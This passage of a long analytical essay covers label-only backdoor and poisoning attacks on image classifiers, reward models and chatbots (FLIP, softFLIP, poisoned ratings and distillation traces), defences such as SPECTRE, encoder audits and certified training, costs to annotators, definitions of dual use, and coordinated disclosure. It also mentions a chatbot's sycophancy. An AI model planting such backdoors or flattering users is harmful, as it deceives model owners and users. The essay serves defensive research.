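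One person could submit two hundred ratings but not 10% of all the ratings on a popular service, so the risk depends heavily on whether an attack needs a certain number of false examples or a certain share. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that poisoning depends on the number, which would make a large user base poor protection. If attacks through ratings depend on the share instead, a lone user of a big service can do little. The uncertainty affects paid annotation too, because if the number matters, the percentages from 2023 and 2024 would overstate what an attacker of a much larger dataset needs.

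### Labels from another party's model

In distillation, whoever controls the teacher model controls every label. No other workers can outvote them, so they don't need accomplices. Of the three pipelines, distillation gives a single outsider the most power.

It also lets him hide the corruption in soft labels, though how well that works depends on the trigger. Jha and colleagues tried softFLIP on a smaller network, with correct labels making up 90% of the mixture. The backdoor worked 25% of the time with their usual trigger, 100% of the time with a more conspicuous one, and almost never with one that alters only a few pixels.

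A bigger obstacle is that the attacker needs the student's training pictures in advance to use softFLIP. He has them if the student's developer uses a public dataset. If the pictures are private and the developer sends them one at a time over the internet, the attacker has to answer each request before he has seen the rest. If he gives the teacher away as a file, he never sees the private pictures.

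The evidence for distillation is also thinner than for crowdsourced labels. Dey and Islam reproduced FLIP but did not test distillation, so the only figures for softFLIP come from the team that invented it.

Chatbot developers can also replace human annotators with a large model. Baumgärtner and colleagues mention methods that obtain preference labels from systems such as GPT-4. The company behind the model then supplies all the labels that a crowd of annotators would have supplied.

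Researchers rely on other people's models in a similar way when they measure results. Hillel and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether their chatbot's answers were poisoned. They checked a large sample of its verdicts by hand, and all of them matched human judgement. This is a sensible test for ordinary mistakes, but it would miss a labeller that gives wrong answers only when a trigger is present, unless the sample happened to include the trigger.

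### Whether anyone has done it

Jha and colleagues justify their work by pointing to what colluding workers could do, but they cite no case in which workers did it. Their evidence, like that of Dey and Islam, comes from experiments on public datasets. These experiments show that the attack is possible under certain conditions, but they can't be used to estimate how often anyone attempts it.

A large share of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models to help produce their answers, presumably to save time. The marketplace's checks did not prevent this widespread and fairly crude departure from what buyers expected, and buyers could easily have believed they were getting human judgement. Careful sabotage would be harder to notice, but fewer workers would have a motive for it, since every worker gains a little by cutting corners and a backdoor is only worth planting for someone who has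 a use for it.

Some people might have a use for such an attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that marketing teams would like chatbots to praise their products and disparage those of competitors. RankPoison is meant to make answers longer, which would bring in more money for a service that charges by length. It is less obvious who would profit from a classifier that mistakes trucks for deer, and attackers would have to find a deployed classifier whose mistakes would benefit them.

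Feedback has also changed a chatbot's behaviour without any attacker. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them, as an example of the risks of learning from user ratings. The disclosure shows that ratings can affect a product in ways its developer didn't intend, but it isn't evidence of poisoning.

A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. The model's owner doesn't know the trigger, so standard tests reveal little. Rando and Tramèr found that their reward models kept their accuracy on ordinary comparisons even when 10% of the training data was poisonous. In tests by Hillel and colleagues, a model's score on general knowledge and reasoning fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, a drop small enough that a company would often see one like it for innocent reasons.

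If a backdoor misfired in public, people would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Classifiers confuse dogs with cats and chatbots get facts wrong, so one bad answer is no reason to search the training labels. Someone who did search them would find wrong labels in any crowdsourced dataset and would have to show that some were deliberate. That is difficult if the dataset's owner kept only the majority answers, or if the platform never revealed who the workers were. A company that did find proof might prefer not to publish it.

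However, such attacks might be rare. Rando and Tramèr note that people regularly get harmful answers out of the best chatbots with just a cleverly written prompt. Someone who can do that has little reason to spend months working as an annotator. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who needs the same behaviour reliably, over a long period and from a model he can't easily fool in other ways. Fewer attackers fit this description, though they may be the ones a model's owner has most reason to worry about.

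## Defences that can be published with the attack, and who pays for them

No company can patch a label-only backdoor, so a researcher who publishes one can only recommend precautions to model owners and labelling platforms, who must decide whether the precautions are worth the money. A precaution is useful only if it works for an owner who doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the data, what the trigger is or how many labels are wrong.

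### Checks during labelling

As the voting example showed, having several workers label each picture works well against a small group of colluders if the platform assigns tasks at random. But it is expensive. Collecting three labels for each of 50,000 pictures means paying for 100,000 extra labels, nearly all of which will confirm a label that was already right.

Test questions are cheaper. The platform adds pictures with known correct labels to each worker's tasks and drops workers who get too many of them wrong. This catches people who answer at random, but a FLIP attacker answers almost everything honestly. Suppose honest workers mislabel 5% of pictures, and an attacker also mislabels the 2% of pictures that are on his group's list. His error rate is 6.9% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05). On 50 test questions, an honest worker makes 2.5 mistakes on average and the attacker about 3.5.

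The platform would need about 1,300 test questions per worker to catch nine in ten such colluders while wrongly flagging one honest worker in twenty. If 100 workers shared the 150,000 answers needed for a three-way vote, each would have 1,500 real tasks, so the tests would nearly double the work. Colluders who compared notes might also recognise the test pictures and answer those correctly.

An owner could instead pay an expert to check the labels by hand. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, point out that the cost of careful checking grows with every example. They cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned pictures, but the attackers in that study had subtly altered the pictures and left the labels alone. A truck labelled "deer" is much easier to spot. The expert doesn't have to decide whether a wrong label is malicious or careless, because correcting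 it removes the harm either way. But without a hint about where to look, finding 1,000 wrong labels among 50,000 means checking nearly all of them.

### Searching the trained model

Several automated defences are meant to provide that hint. The owner trains a model on the suspect labels and examines the short list of numbers to which the model reduces each training picture just before giving its answer. Pictures that the model processes in similar ways have similar numbers. If some labels have planted a backdoor, the pictures carrying them may form an unusual group within their assigned class. The owner deletes that group and retrains the model.

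Jha and colleagues tested three versions of this idea against FLIP. K-means splits each class into two clusters and looks for the attacker's pictures in one of them. PCA finds the direction in which a class varies most and removes the pictures furthest along it. Bad labels can mislead these methods by distorting the averages used to find them. The third version, SPECTRE, reduces this problem by using statistics that a minority of bad points can't easily distort, then looks for pictures that don't fit.

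The table shows how often the attack succeeded with 1,500 changed labels.

| Trigger | No defence | k-means | PCA | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in the main experiments | 99.8% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 1.7% |
| A more conspicuous one | 99.9% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 3.4% |
| One that alters only a few pixels | 29.9% | 30.4% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The first two defences failed against both triggers that worked well. SPECTRE stopped all three triggers, and with the main one it also raised clean accuracy from 89.9% to 91.5% because it removed many wrong labels. Two of FLIP's three inventors, Hayase and Oh, had helped create SPECTRE two years earlier, so they were well placed to offer a remedy but also had some interest in recommending this one.

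Jha and colleagues' defence experiments used ordinary labels, so they don't show whether SPECTRE would also stop softFLIP.

### Comparing labels with the pictures

In October 2026, Dey and Islam worked out what SPECTRE requires of its user and looked for a less demanding defence. They suspected that the main weakness of these defences was the model being examined. A model trained on wrong labels has already learned to represent the mislabelled pictures as if their labels were right.

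To test this, they ran the same check on several sets of picture representations. The check finds each picture's 20 most similar pictures and counts how many have a different label. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1.

For an attack that makes the model classify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 on the poisoned model's own representations, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.967 on representations from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without the dataset's labels. An encoder turns images into lists of numbers without having to classify them, and nobody trained this one further on the suspect data.

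That comparison could just mean that DINOv2 is a better network, so Dey and Islam trained the poisoned model's architecture again on correct labels. The check then scored 0.995, which shows that the architecture was good enough and that fitting the wrong labels had spoiled its representations. This third version is only an experimental control, because an owner who had the correct labels would have nothing to check.

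Dey and Islam's best defence also uses the frozen encoder, but compares each picture with the average picture of each class. A label is suspicious if the picture fits another class better. The owner deletes the most suspicious pictures and trains on the rest. They tried this audit on four pairs of classes, with 1,500 wrong labels each time.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Success after SPECTRE | Success after the audit |
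|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks classified as deer | 99.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Cars classified as trucks | 99.4% | – | 24.6% |
| Cats classified as dogs | 94.4% | – | 24.4% |
| Dogs classified as cats | 94.7% | 51.3% | 24.3% |

For trucks and deer, SPECTRE deleted 20% of the training pictures and the audit deleted 6%. Clean accuracy was 90.9% after SPECTRE and 92.2% after the audit, compared with 92.6% for a model trained on correct labels. When both methods must catch 90% of the wrong labels, SPECTRE also deletes 8,555 correctly labelled pictures and the audit deletes 69.

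SPECTRE does much better if it is given the class that contains the wrong labels. It is then roughly as efficient as the audit on dogs and cats, but a real owner wouldn't know which class that is.

After the audit, about a quarter of the attack still worked on the three harder pairs, though a little of what remained for dogs and cats was ordinary confusion between similar animals. Dey and Islam explain why these pairs are harder by counting the pictures that could take the wrong label without looking out of place among their neighbours. They found 265 dogs that could pass as cats, 82 cats that could pass as dogs, 72 cars that could pass as trucks, and no trucks that could pass as deer.

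An owner can't tell from this count how well the audit will work. The surviving attack was equally strong at counts of 72 and 265. Dey and Islam trained models for only one of the dataset's 29 class pairs with a count of zero. Calculating the count also requires correct labels.

An owner could easily choose the wrong tool if they rely on published detection scores. On dogs and cats, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of pictures, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit. AUROC measures how well a method ranks all 50,000 labels, but the owner deletes only the pictures at the top of the ranking.

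All of these results come from one small dataset and one trigger, because Dey and Islam drew no conclusions about defending against the conspicuous trigger, which they had failed to reproduce at full strength. DINOv2 is also already good at distinguishing this kind of picture. Without further training, it can classify 96.3% of them correctly from their nearest neighbours, and it may be much less useful for medical scans or satellite images. An attacker who plans around the audit can get nearly all of their wrong labels on dogs and cats past it.

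The audit takes little compute. Encoding the pictures took 8% as long as training the model, and scoring the labels took less than a second. SPECTRE requires the owner to train one model just to examine it and another on the cleaned data, which doubles the compute needed for training. A small company could afford the audit if its pictures are of a kind that a public encoder handles well.

### Adding clean data

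*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can sometimes make a backdoor stronger, so buying more labels from a trusted source to dilute the bad ones may not be a reliable defence, even if it seems simpler.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that contained a trigger and were labelled "7". The training data also included clean pictures (correctly labelled and without the trigger) of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the trigger to test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified 9.8% of them as "7". Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean pictures of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

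Clarke and colleagues suggest that the first model couldn't learn which feature explained the label "7", because every training picture of a 0, for example, had both the shape of a 0 and the trigger. With clean pictures of the same digits in the training data, the shape no longer predicted "7", so the model learned to link the label to the trigger.

They saw the same pattern in a language model. 5,000 poisoned examples alone never made the model answer in German when a particular name appeared in the prompt. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind mixed in, the model did so 72% of the time.

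These results don't directly apply to FLIP, because the effect depends on a trigger in the training inputs and FLIP's training images have none. Other research has found that clean data weakens a poison or makes no difference. Still, an owner shouldn't assume that extra clean labels will help, or that a batch is safe because a model trained on it alone behaved well.

### Training with a guarantee

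The defences so far work against the attacks researchers have tried on them, but a new attack might defeat them. Certified training guarantees mathematically that a particular prediction would stay the same however an attacker changed a certain number of labels.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual predictions. Imagine flipping each training label at random with probability *q*, training a classifier, and repeating this many times. The final prediction is the answer that most of these classifiers give. The random flips blur the effect of any particular label, so an attacker would have to change many labels to overturn a large majority. With two classes, if a share *p* of the classifiers agree, the simplest version of the guarantee covers up to

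log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q / (1 − q)))

changed labels, rounded down. If *q* is 0.4, a 90% majority is safe against 6 changes and a 99% majority against 19. More random flipping makes the guarantee stronger for a given majority, but large majorities become harder to get.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided training all these classifiers by using a simple linear classifier for which they could calculate the combined effect of the random flips. Their method correctly classified half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures with a guarantee against 175 changed labels.

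*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) shows how neural networks can guarantee that a prediction will survive a limited number of changed labels. The method divides the training labels into groups, trains a separate classifier on each group and predicts the class with the most votes. Each label belongs to one group, so changing it can affect only one vote. Suppose 851 of 1,000 classifiers vote for "truck" and 100 vote for "deer". An attacker who changes 375 labels can switch at most 375 votes from "truck" to "deer", which leaves "truck" ahead by 476 to 475.

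Every classifier can also learn from all the pictures without their labels, so the method is well suited to defending against label-only attacks, in which the owner trusts the pictures. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

| Number of classifiers | Changed labels tolerated for half of the test pictures | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| 250 | 124 | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

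The guarantee covers any picture the model receives, including one with a trigger, as long as the classifiers' vote is lopsided enough. But the figures come from ordinary pictures, and a trigger might make the vote closer. With 1,000 classifiers, the method can never guarantee a prediction against more than 500 changes, so it gives no guarantee against FLIP with 1,000 wrong labels. It looks better suited to the later attack by Xu and colleagues, which needs only about 45 wrong labels on the same dataset. Certified training thus best covers attacks that need few wrong labels, which are also the easiest for a lone annotator to carry out.

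Levine and Feizi assume the worst case, in which one wrong label is enough to change a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many it takes. With their type of network, an ensemble of 10 classifiers tolerated 219 changed labels for half of the correctly classified pictures, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. A single model trained on all the labels kept some guaranteed accuracy up to 1,000 changes, the number FLIP needs to succeed almost every time. But the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for the ones people build.

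Guarantees also get harder to provide when each class has few examples. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training pictures per class, so if an owner divided the training set into 1,000 groups, at least half would have no example of any given class.

A limit on the number of wrong labels is even less suited to distillation, where it is useless against a dishonest teacher because the teacher can corrupt every label slightly. As a partial defence, the student's developer could keep only the most likely class from each soft label. In the softFLIP experiment where correct labels made up 80% of the mixture, this would have restored every correct label. An attacker would then have to make some of the top classes wrong, and an audit could look for those errors. However, the developer would lose the extra information that makes soft labels useful.

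In an audit of preference labels, a label that conflicts with similar examples may just reflect an unusual opinion.

### Who pays

The model's owner pays for extra labels and computing time, but may pass some of the cost on to annotators. With a fixed budget, buying three answers per picture instead of one means labelling a third as many pictures or paying annotators a third as much for each answer.

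Annotators can lose income if buyers use these checks to decide whom to pay. On Mechanical Turk, a buyer could reject an answer without paying for it. Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, which other buyers used to decide who could take their tasks. A worker whose answer was wrongly rejected could therefore lose future work as well as the payment.

False accusations would be common if dishonest annotators are rare. In a workforce of 1,000 with 10 colluders, a rule that catches nine in ten colluders and wrongly flags one honest worker in twenty would flag 9 colluders and about 50 honest people.

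Majority voting can also cost honest workers their pay. In the earlier example, where 10% of workers colluded, two colluders outvoted an honest worker on about 27 of the 1,000 targeted pictures. On those pictures, a buyer who refused to pay anyone who disagreed with the majority would have paid the colluders and rejected the only correct answer.

The new audits would also be poor evidence against individual workers. At the setting that Dey and Islam consider usable in practice, the neighbour check flagged 2,728 labels in the attack on dogs and cats. These included 67.7% of the 1,500 wrong labels, but about 1,700 of the flagged labels were correct. On trucks and deer, about 1,600 of the 2,981 flagged labels were correct. An owner can delete 1,700 good labels from a set of 50,000 without much harm to the model, but withholding payment for them would be unfair to the workers who supplied them.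 Workers might also start avoiding unusual pictures or giving the answer they expect others to give.

Identity checks would strengthen voting by making it harder for one person to cast several votes under different names. But every worker would have to hand over personal documents, and people without acceptable documents could lose access to the work. The checks also wouldn't stop several real people from colluding.

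Monitoring workers' screens might catch those who let a language model do their tasks, but it would be much less useful for catching a FLIP attacker, because choosing the wrong label on purpose looks the same as choosing it by mistake. Workers would give up privacy for little protection against this attack. A worker accused unfairly might also struggle to appeal, especially on projects where annotators know the customer only as "the client".

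Neither measure affects an employee of the labelling firm who edits the finished file. Checking the delivered labels covers both insiders and dishonest workers, and owners can do it without collecting information about the workers.

Researchers who publish an attack can therefore recommend checking labels after delivery, and add that a flagged label is no reason to withhold pay. The owner could buy two more labels for each flagged picture instead of deleting it. In the truck and deer experiment, this would take about 6,000 extra labels, compared with 100,000 for a three-way vote on every picture. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, but they suggest relabelling as a next step.

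## What "dual use" means for an attack on training labels

Dey and Islam could test their audit on a realistic attack because Jha and colleagues had published one, called FLIP. The same publication could help a dishonest annotator. Researchers call knowledge that can help both defenders and attackers "dual use", but arms-control officials, biologists and language researchers define the term differently, and whether attacks like FLIP count as dual use depends on the definition.

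### Civilian and military uses

In arms control, a dual-use technology is one intended for civilians that armed forces can also use (National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, 2004). The European Union defines the term similarly, but Kaffee, Arora and colleagues consider that definition too narrow for most language technology (*Thorny Roses*, 2023).

Defining dual use as having both civilian and military uses is also too narrow for attacks on labels. A dishonest annotator and the company whose model he corrupts are both civilian. If the company sold the model to an army, the attack would then have a military use, even though the method and the paper describing it had not changed.

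### Research of concern

A few years after the anthrax letters of 2001, the National Research Council worried that biologists' techniques for studying life and curing disease could also help hostile governments or individuals make weapons. For example, some methods of weakening a live virus for a vaccine also have offensive uses. The Council thought nobody could draw a general line in advance between acceptable and unacceptable research. But it picked out seven "experiments of concern", such as making a germ more lethal or a vaccine useless, and wanted researchers to get approval from local biosafety committees before doing them.

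The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined dual use research as legitimate research whose results people could use for good or harm. Much of science fits that definition, so the policy focused on research "of concern", whose results someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. Experts had to see a real chance of this, not just a remote technical possibility.

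The policy covered only biology, but its two levels are useful for thinking about attacks on labels. FLIP is dual use research in the broad sense. It probably wouldn't be "of concern", because an annotator would have to adapt the code to a private dataset, see much of that dataset and later get the trigger into a picture. The error in its example, mistaking trucks for deer, also doesn't threaten public health. The 2025 attack by Xu and colleagues is closer to being "of concern", since it can work for someone who sees only a tenth of the data. It would be closer still if researchers showed that it worked on a medical classifier.

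In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced these rules. "Dual use" now appears only in the names of the old policies. The new policy bans federal funding for experiments that are likely enough to produce any of seven dangerous outcomes, such as a germ that resists treatment or escapes detection, if the consequences for society could be serious.

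A similar list for machine learning would probably include attacks that defeat a known defence, the kind of work Jha and colleagues invited. But the comparison with germs is loose, because a germ can spread by itself, whereas somebody has to corrupt each dataset separately.

### Malicious reuse

Kaffee and colleagues wanted a definition of dual use for natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text. They surveyed researchers in 2022 and received 48 complete responses. A slight majority agreed with their draft definition, but many found it vague. The final version depends on intent, and defines dual use as the "malicious reuse" of research products developed without harmful intent.

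It leaves out unintended harm, such as a translation program that reproduces stereotypes about men and women. It also leaves out work whose main use is harmful, and gives the example of software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime.

Kaffee and colleagues turned the survey into a checklist of eight questions. Researchers state whether they have described the intended use of their work, and whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. They also state whether they used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them to think about misuse, and whether an ethics board reviewed and approved the work.

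The questions about harm don't help much with attack papers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that for security research the answer will usually be "yes". An army or a police force could own the classifier that FLIP corrupts, so the answer would be "yes" whether the attack worked 1% or 99% of the time. The checklist also has no questions about how much an attacker would learn, who could carry out the attack or whether a defence exists. Its questions about intended use and ethical review would at least have prompted a discussion of harm in the FLIP paper, which has no section on ethics.

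### Misuse and information hazards

Dual use is a property that research can have before anyone misuses it. Lent and colleagues give the example of remote desktop software, which technicians use to repair customers' computers and criminals use to keep control of computers they have broken into. The software is dual use in both cases, but only the criminals misuse it. Defining dual use as "malicious reuse" blurs this distinction between a property and an act. FLIP has been dual use since its publication in 2023, even if nobody has ever misused it.

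*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information doesn't need to have a good use, and nobody needs to have bad intentions, but the information must be true. A paper that exaggerated the strength of a defence could harm the owners who trusted it, but it would not be an information hazard in this sense.

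Several of Bostrom's types fit publications about attacks on labels.

| Type of hazard | Where the risk comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | Annotators learn that labels alone can plant a backdoor |
| Data hazard | Specific data or instructions | Researchers release attack code |
| Attention hazard | Drawing attention to something already public | A survey singles out the most effective published attack |
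| Enemy hazard | An adversary becomes stronger by learning something | An attacker learns which defence an owner uses |

Withholding code reduces the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard, because a capable programmer may need only the idea. Repeating an attack can create an attention hazard even if the attack was already public, so prior publication is only a partial excuse. Bostrom also describes an "information system hazard", in which certain inputs make a computer system behave badly. That term fits the corrupted labels better than the paper about them.

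Bostrom's list covers ways to do harm but doesn't measure them against the benefits of publishing. A paper with three of these hazards isn't necessarily more dangerous than a paper with one.

### Whether an attack paper has two uses

FLIP produces wrong labels that make a model misbehave, and its only obvious peaceful use is testing defences. One could argue that it isn't dual use at all, because its direct function is to attack. Unlike vaccine research, which would be worth doing even if there were no terrorists, there would be little reason to run FLIP if all annotators were honest. On this view, FLIP only helps defenders with a problem that it makes worse.

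The reply is that an attack paper's direct function is measurement, because an owner can't learn whether a defence works without an attack to test it against. The published uses of FLIP support this, since Xu and colleagues used it as a benchmark and Dey and Islam used it to test defences.

Both descriptions are accurate. Stopping a weak attack shows little about a defence, so researchers have a good reason to develop stronger attacks, which would also be more useful to a criminal. Knowing what the method does is therefore not enough to settle the dispute.

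The 2024 US definition avoids the problem because it depends on whether the research has a legitimate purpose, and FLIP does. Under Kaffee and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether testing or attacking is the "primary" use. Work that falls outside their definition can still be harmful. They exclude the prediction of reoffending, for example, because they regard its main use as harmful. An author who argues that a paper isn't dual use because it is made for attacking therefore concedes that its main use is harmful, which is worse than being dual use.

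The measurement argument is a good reason to give defenders something to test against, but giving everyone a program that can attack new datasets needs further justification.

### Defences that inform attackers

Attackers can learn from a defence paper what owners check. Dey and Islam describe their audit in full and show which pairs of classes it protects least. This helps owners decide where to look more carefully, but it could also help an attacker choose a target.

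Lent and colleagues found that some papers on defending language models describe misuse as unlikely or even impossible. Another paper acknowledges that attackers could study its defence to avoid it. The acknowledgement is more convincing, because Dey and Islam's audit failed on dogs and cats against an attacker who planned around it.

The audit easily fits "malicious reuse" because its main use is benign and an attacker would be repurposing it. Kaffee and colleagues' definition therefore covers this defence paper more clearly than it covers FLIP, although FLIP is probably more useful to a dishonest annotator.

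### Backdoors that identify a dataset's owner

*Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how some dataset owners corrupt their own data to prove that somebody used it without permission. The owner changes selected examples or labels before releasing the dataset, so that a model trained on it will respond to certain inputs in a recognisable way. The owner can later send those inputs to a suspect model and use a statistical test to decide whether it responds that way.

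*HoneyImage* (2025) describes one method, a conventional backdoor, that adds a pattern to the corner of some pictures and gives them all the same label, such as "cat". In principle, an owner who wanted to leave every picture untouched could use a label-only backdoor instead. But honest users would then receive a dataset with wrong labels, which would make their models somewhat less accurate.

Owners can also mark the pictures without changing the labels, as *X-Mark* (2026) does for medical images. The owner can test a suspect model just by sending it marked images and checking whether it misclassifies them in the expected way. *CBW* (2025) adapts backdoor marks to voice recordings used to train systems that verify who is speaking, to make such data safer to share and trade.

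Backdoors therefore have a use besides attacking models and testing defences, which weakens the claim that attack is their only direct function. However, people who have permission to use a marked dataset also get the backdoor, and *HoneyImage* warns that the misclassifications can harm them. *From Compression to Accountability* (2026) adds that marks which alter labels or cause misclassification make predictions unstable and may create new weaknesses. Anyone who discovered the trigger could try it on every model trained on the data, which would be particularly worrying if those models read medical scans.

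### Poisoned outputs that deter copying

Companies that own large language models may want to stop competitors from distilling them. A competitor can train a student model on the teacher's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that the teacher writes before its answer. These traces serve as the student's labels.

In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), the owner adjusts how likely the teacher is to choose each next piece of text. The adjustment favours text that the original model might plausibly have produced but that is less useful for training a student. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead proposes rewriting the traces, which reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%.

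This is data poisoning without a backdoor, because it only makes the student model learn less well. But the company is in the same position as someone who shares a teacher model that gives deliberately misleading outputs.

The company's motive may be commercial, but there is also a safety argument. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that distilled models often lose their teachers' safety training, so copying can produce a capable model with fewer restraints. It also tries to make poisoned traces harder to notice, which the operator of a malicious teacher model would want too.

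This protection may also harm ordinary customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling could make the teacher model switch to another language while reasoning about an English question. The final answer could still be right, so testing the teacher's accuracy wouldn't reveal the damage to its reasoning. A customer who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer would be worse off.

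Whether this counts as dual use under Kaffee and colleagues' definition depends partly on who is judging. They distinguish harm from "sanction", which is harm that people in power consider justified, such as a penalty for breaking rules. A company might see a damaged student as a fair penalty for a developer who broke its terms of use. The developer could call it sabotage, and people who later rely on the student may never have agreed to those terms.

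### What an author has to estimate

The term "dual use" is too broad to settle whether a paper should be published. It can cover FLIP, an audit that stops most of FLIP, a mark in a medical dataset and a company's protection against copying. The author still has to estimate how much the paper would help an attacker, how many people have the access needed to use it, and whether those at risk have a remedy within their means.

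These estimates differ between attacks that fall under the same definitions. FLIP is mainly useful to an insider at a labelling firm, and owners who train on ordinary pictures already have a fairly easy, though partial, defence against it.

The attack by Xu and colleagues is more useful to a lone annotator, and certified training is a plausible but incomplete defense against it. An author with a similar attack could test such a defense before publication to learn whether the paper offers owners protection or only a warning.

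## Whom to tell when there is no vendor and no patch

An author who has tested a defence against a new attack could share that defence with the people at risk before publishing the attack. Security researchers routinely do this through coordinated disclosure, a procedure they developed for software.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. Under coordinated disclosure, which Lent and colleagues describe with reference to the international standard ISO 29147, the case goes roughly like this:

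1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the browser's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker triages the report, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is.
3. The maker writes and tests a fix.
4. Both sides observe an embargo until the fix is ready or an agreed date arrives.
5. The maker, the researcher or both publish the flaw, with instructions for anyone who still needs to protect themselves.

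Lent and colleagues advise people who attack language models to give 60 to 90 days' notice before publishing. The delay matters because attackers are quick. They cite a 2022 report in which the security firm Rapid7 found that attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Defenders are slower because they have other work to do, and many can only wait for the maker's fix.

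Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call this arrangement a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. Researchers who favoured "full disclosure" published everything at once, so that users knew the danger and vendors had to respond. Vendors wanted silence until they had a fix, and without a deadline some might never have produced one. An embargo with an end date gives each side part of what it wanted. The compromise can still break down. As a warning to vendors who make legal threats or break their commitments, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft products.

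Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) can help when a flaw affects many vendors at once or when a vendor can't be found. Since 1988, the best-known one, CERT/CC, has taken reports from researchers, arranged fixes among the affected vendors and then published advisories. A researcher with nobody else to tell can also share the details with only a CERT or another trusted group.

### Why a label-only backdoor doesn't fit

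Lent and colleagues retell a thought experiment in which researchers discover a serious weakness in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing would let patients make informed decisions about their own bodies, while staying silent would spare them worry about a device that nobody can service. Established moral theories can support either choice.

Model owners can check their labels without anyone's help, so the case for permanent silence is weaker for them than for those patients. But the missing manufacturer is a realistic problem. Amazon's decision to close Mechanical Turk leaves datasets such as ImageNet without the platform that supplied their labels. Even when a platform stays open, the flaw is in supervised learning itself, not in the platform.

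Triage is difficult too, because no single severity rating would be right for every recipient. The same attack can be serious for an owner whose supplier can edit the finished labels and trivial for one who decides every label by vote.

The comparison with software is weakest at the third step, the fix. A browser maker writes one patch and sends it to everybody. Lent and colleagues point out that the remedy for a machine-learning model may be retraining, which can be prohibitively expensive. They give the example of LAION-5B, a public dataset of pictures and captions in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its maintainers took it offline, but this did not change the models already trained on it. Each model's provider had to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk.

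Those providers at least knew the material was in the dataset. Someone who hears about a new label-only backdoor doesn't know whether anyone has used it on their data. Few companies would retrain a large model on that basis, though many could afford to retrain a small image classifier.

There is also no fix to end the embargo, so the researcher has to pick an end date. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who works on open-source software, doubts that embargoes still make sense for some flaws. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily rediscover any flaw a researcher had found with a language model. Stanley also raises the possibility that chatbot companies train on what users type, which could leak an embargoed flaw to other users. A researcher might therefore want to write a private warning without a chatbot's help.

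Others may well rediscover an attack on labels, as Rong and colleagues apparently did. Such an attack probably can't be kept secret for several years, but it has a fair chance of staying secret for 90 days. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on what the people warned can do in that time.

### Who could act within 90 days

Several groups could reduce the danger, even though none could remove it. Given the defences that exist, a plausible plan for each would be:

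| Recipient | What it could do in 90 days | What it could not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling platforms | Assign tasks at random, keep every worker's answers, log changes to finished files | Labels they have already delivered |
| Dataset maintainers | Audit the labels, publish corrections, tell known users | Old copies and models trained on them |
| Hosts of teacher models | Put a warning on models from unknown sources, recommend precautions for distillation | Teachers that people have already downloaded |
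| Large buyers of labels | Audit their labels, get second opinions on suspicious ones, retrain the models that matter most | Wrong labels that the audit misses |

The buyers could probably do the most. They hold the pictures and labels, decide what goes into training, and bear the loss if a model misbehaves. A company with suitable pictures could run an audit like Dey and Islam's in the first week and spend the rest of the period checking the flagged labels.

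The operators of websites where people share teacher models could do the least. They can't find a backdoor by testing a model on ordinary pictures, and they never see the data that users label with it. They could easily add a warning to the model's page, but if every model from an unfamiliar source carries the same warning, users may stop reading it.

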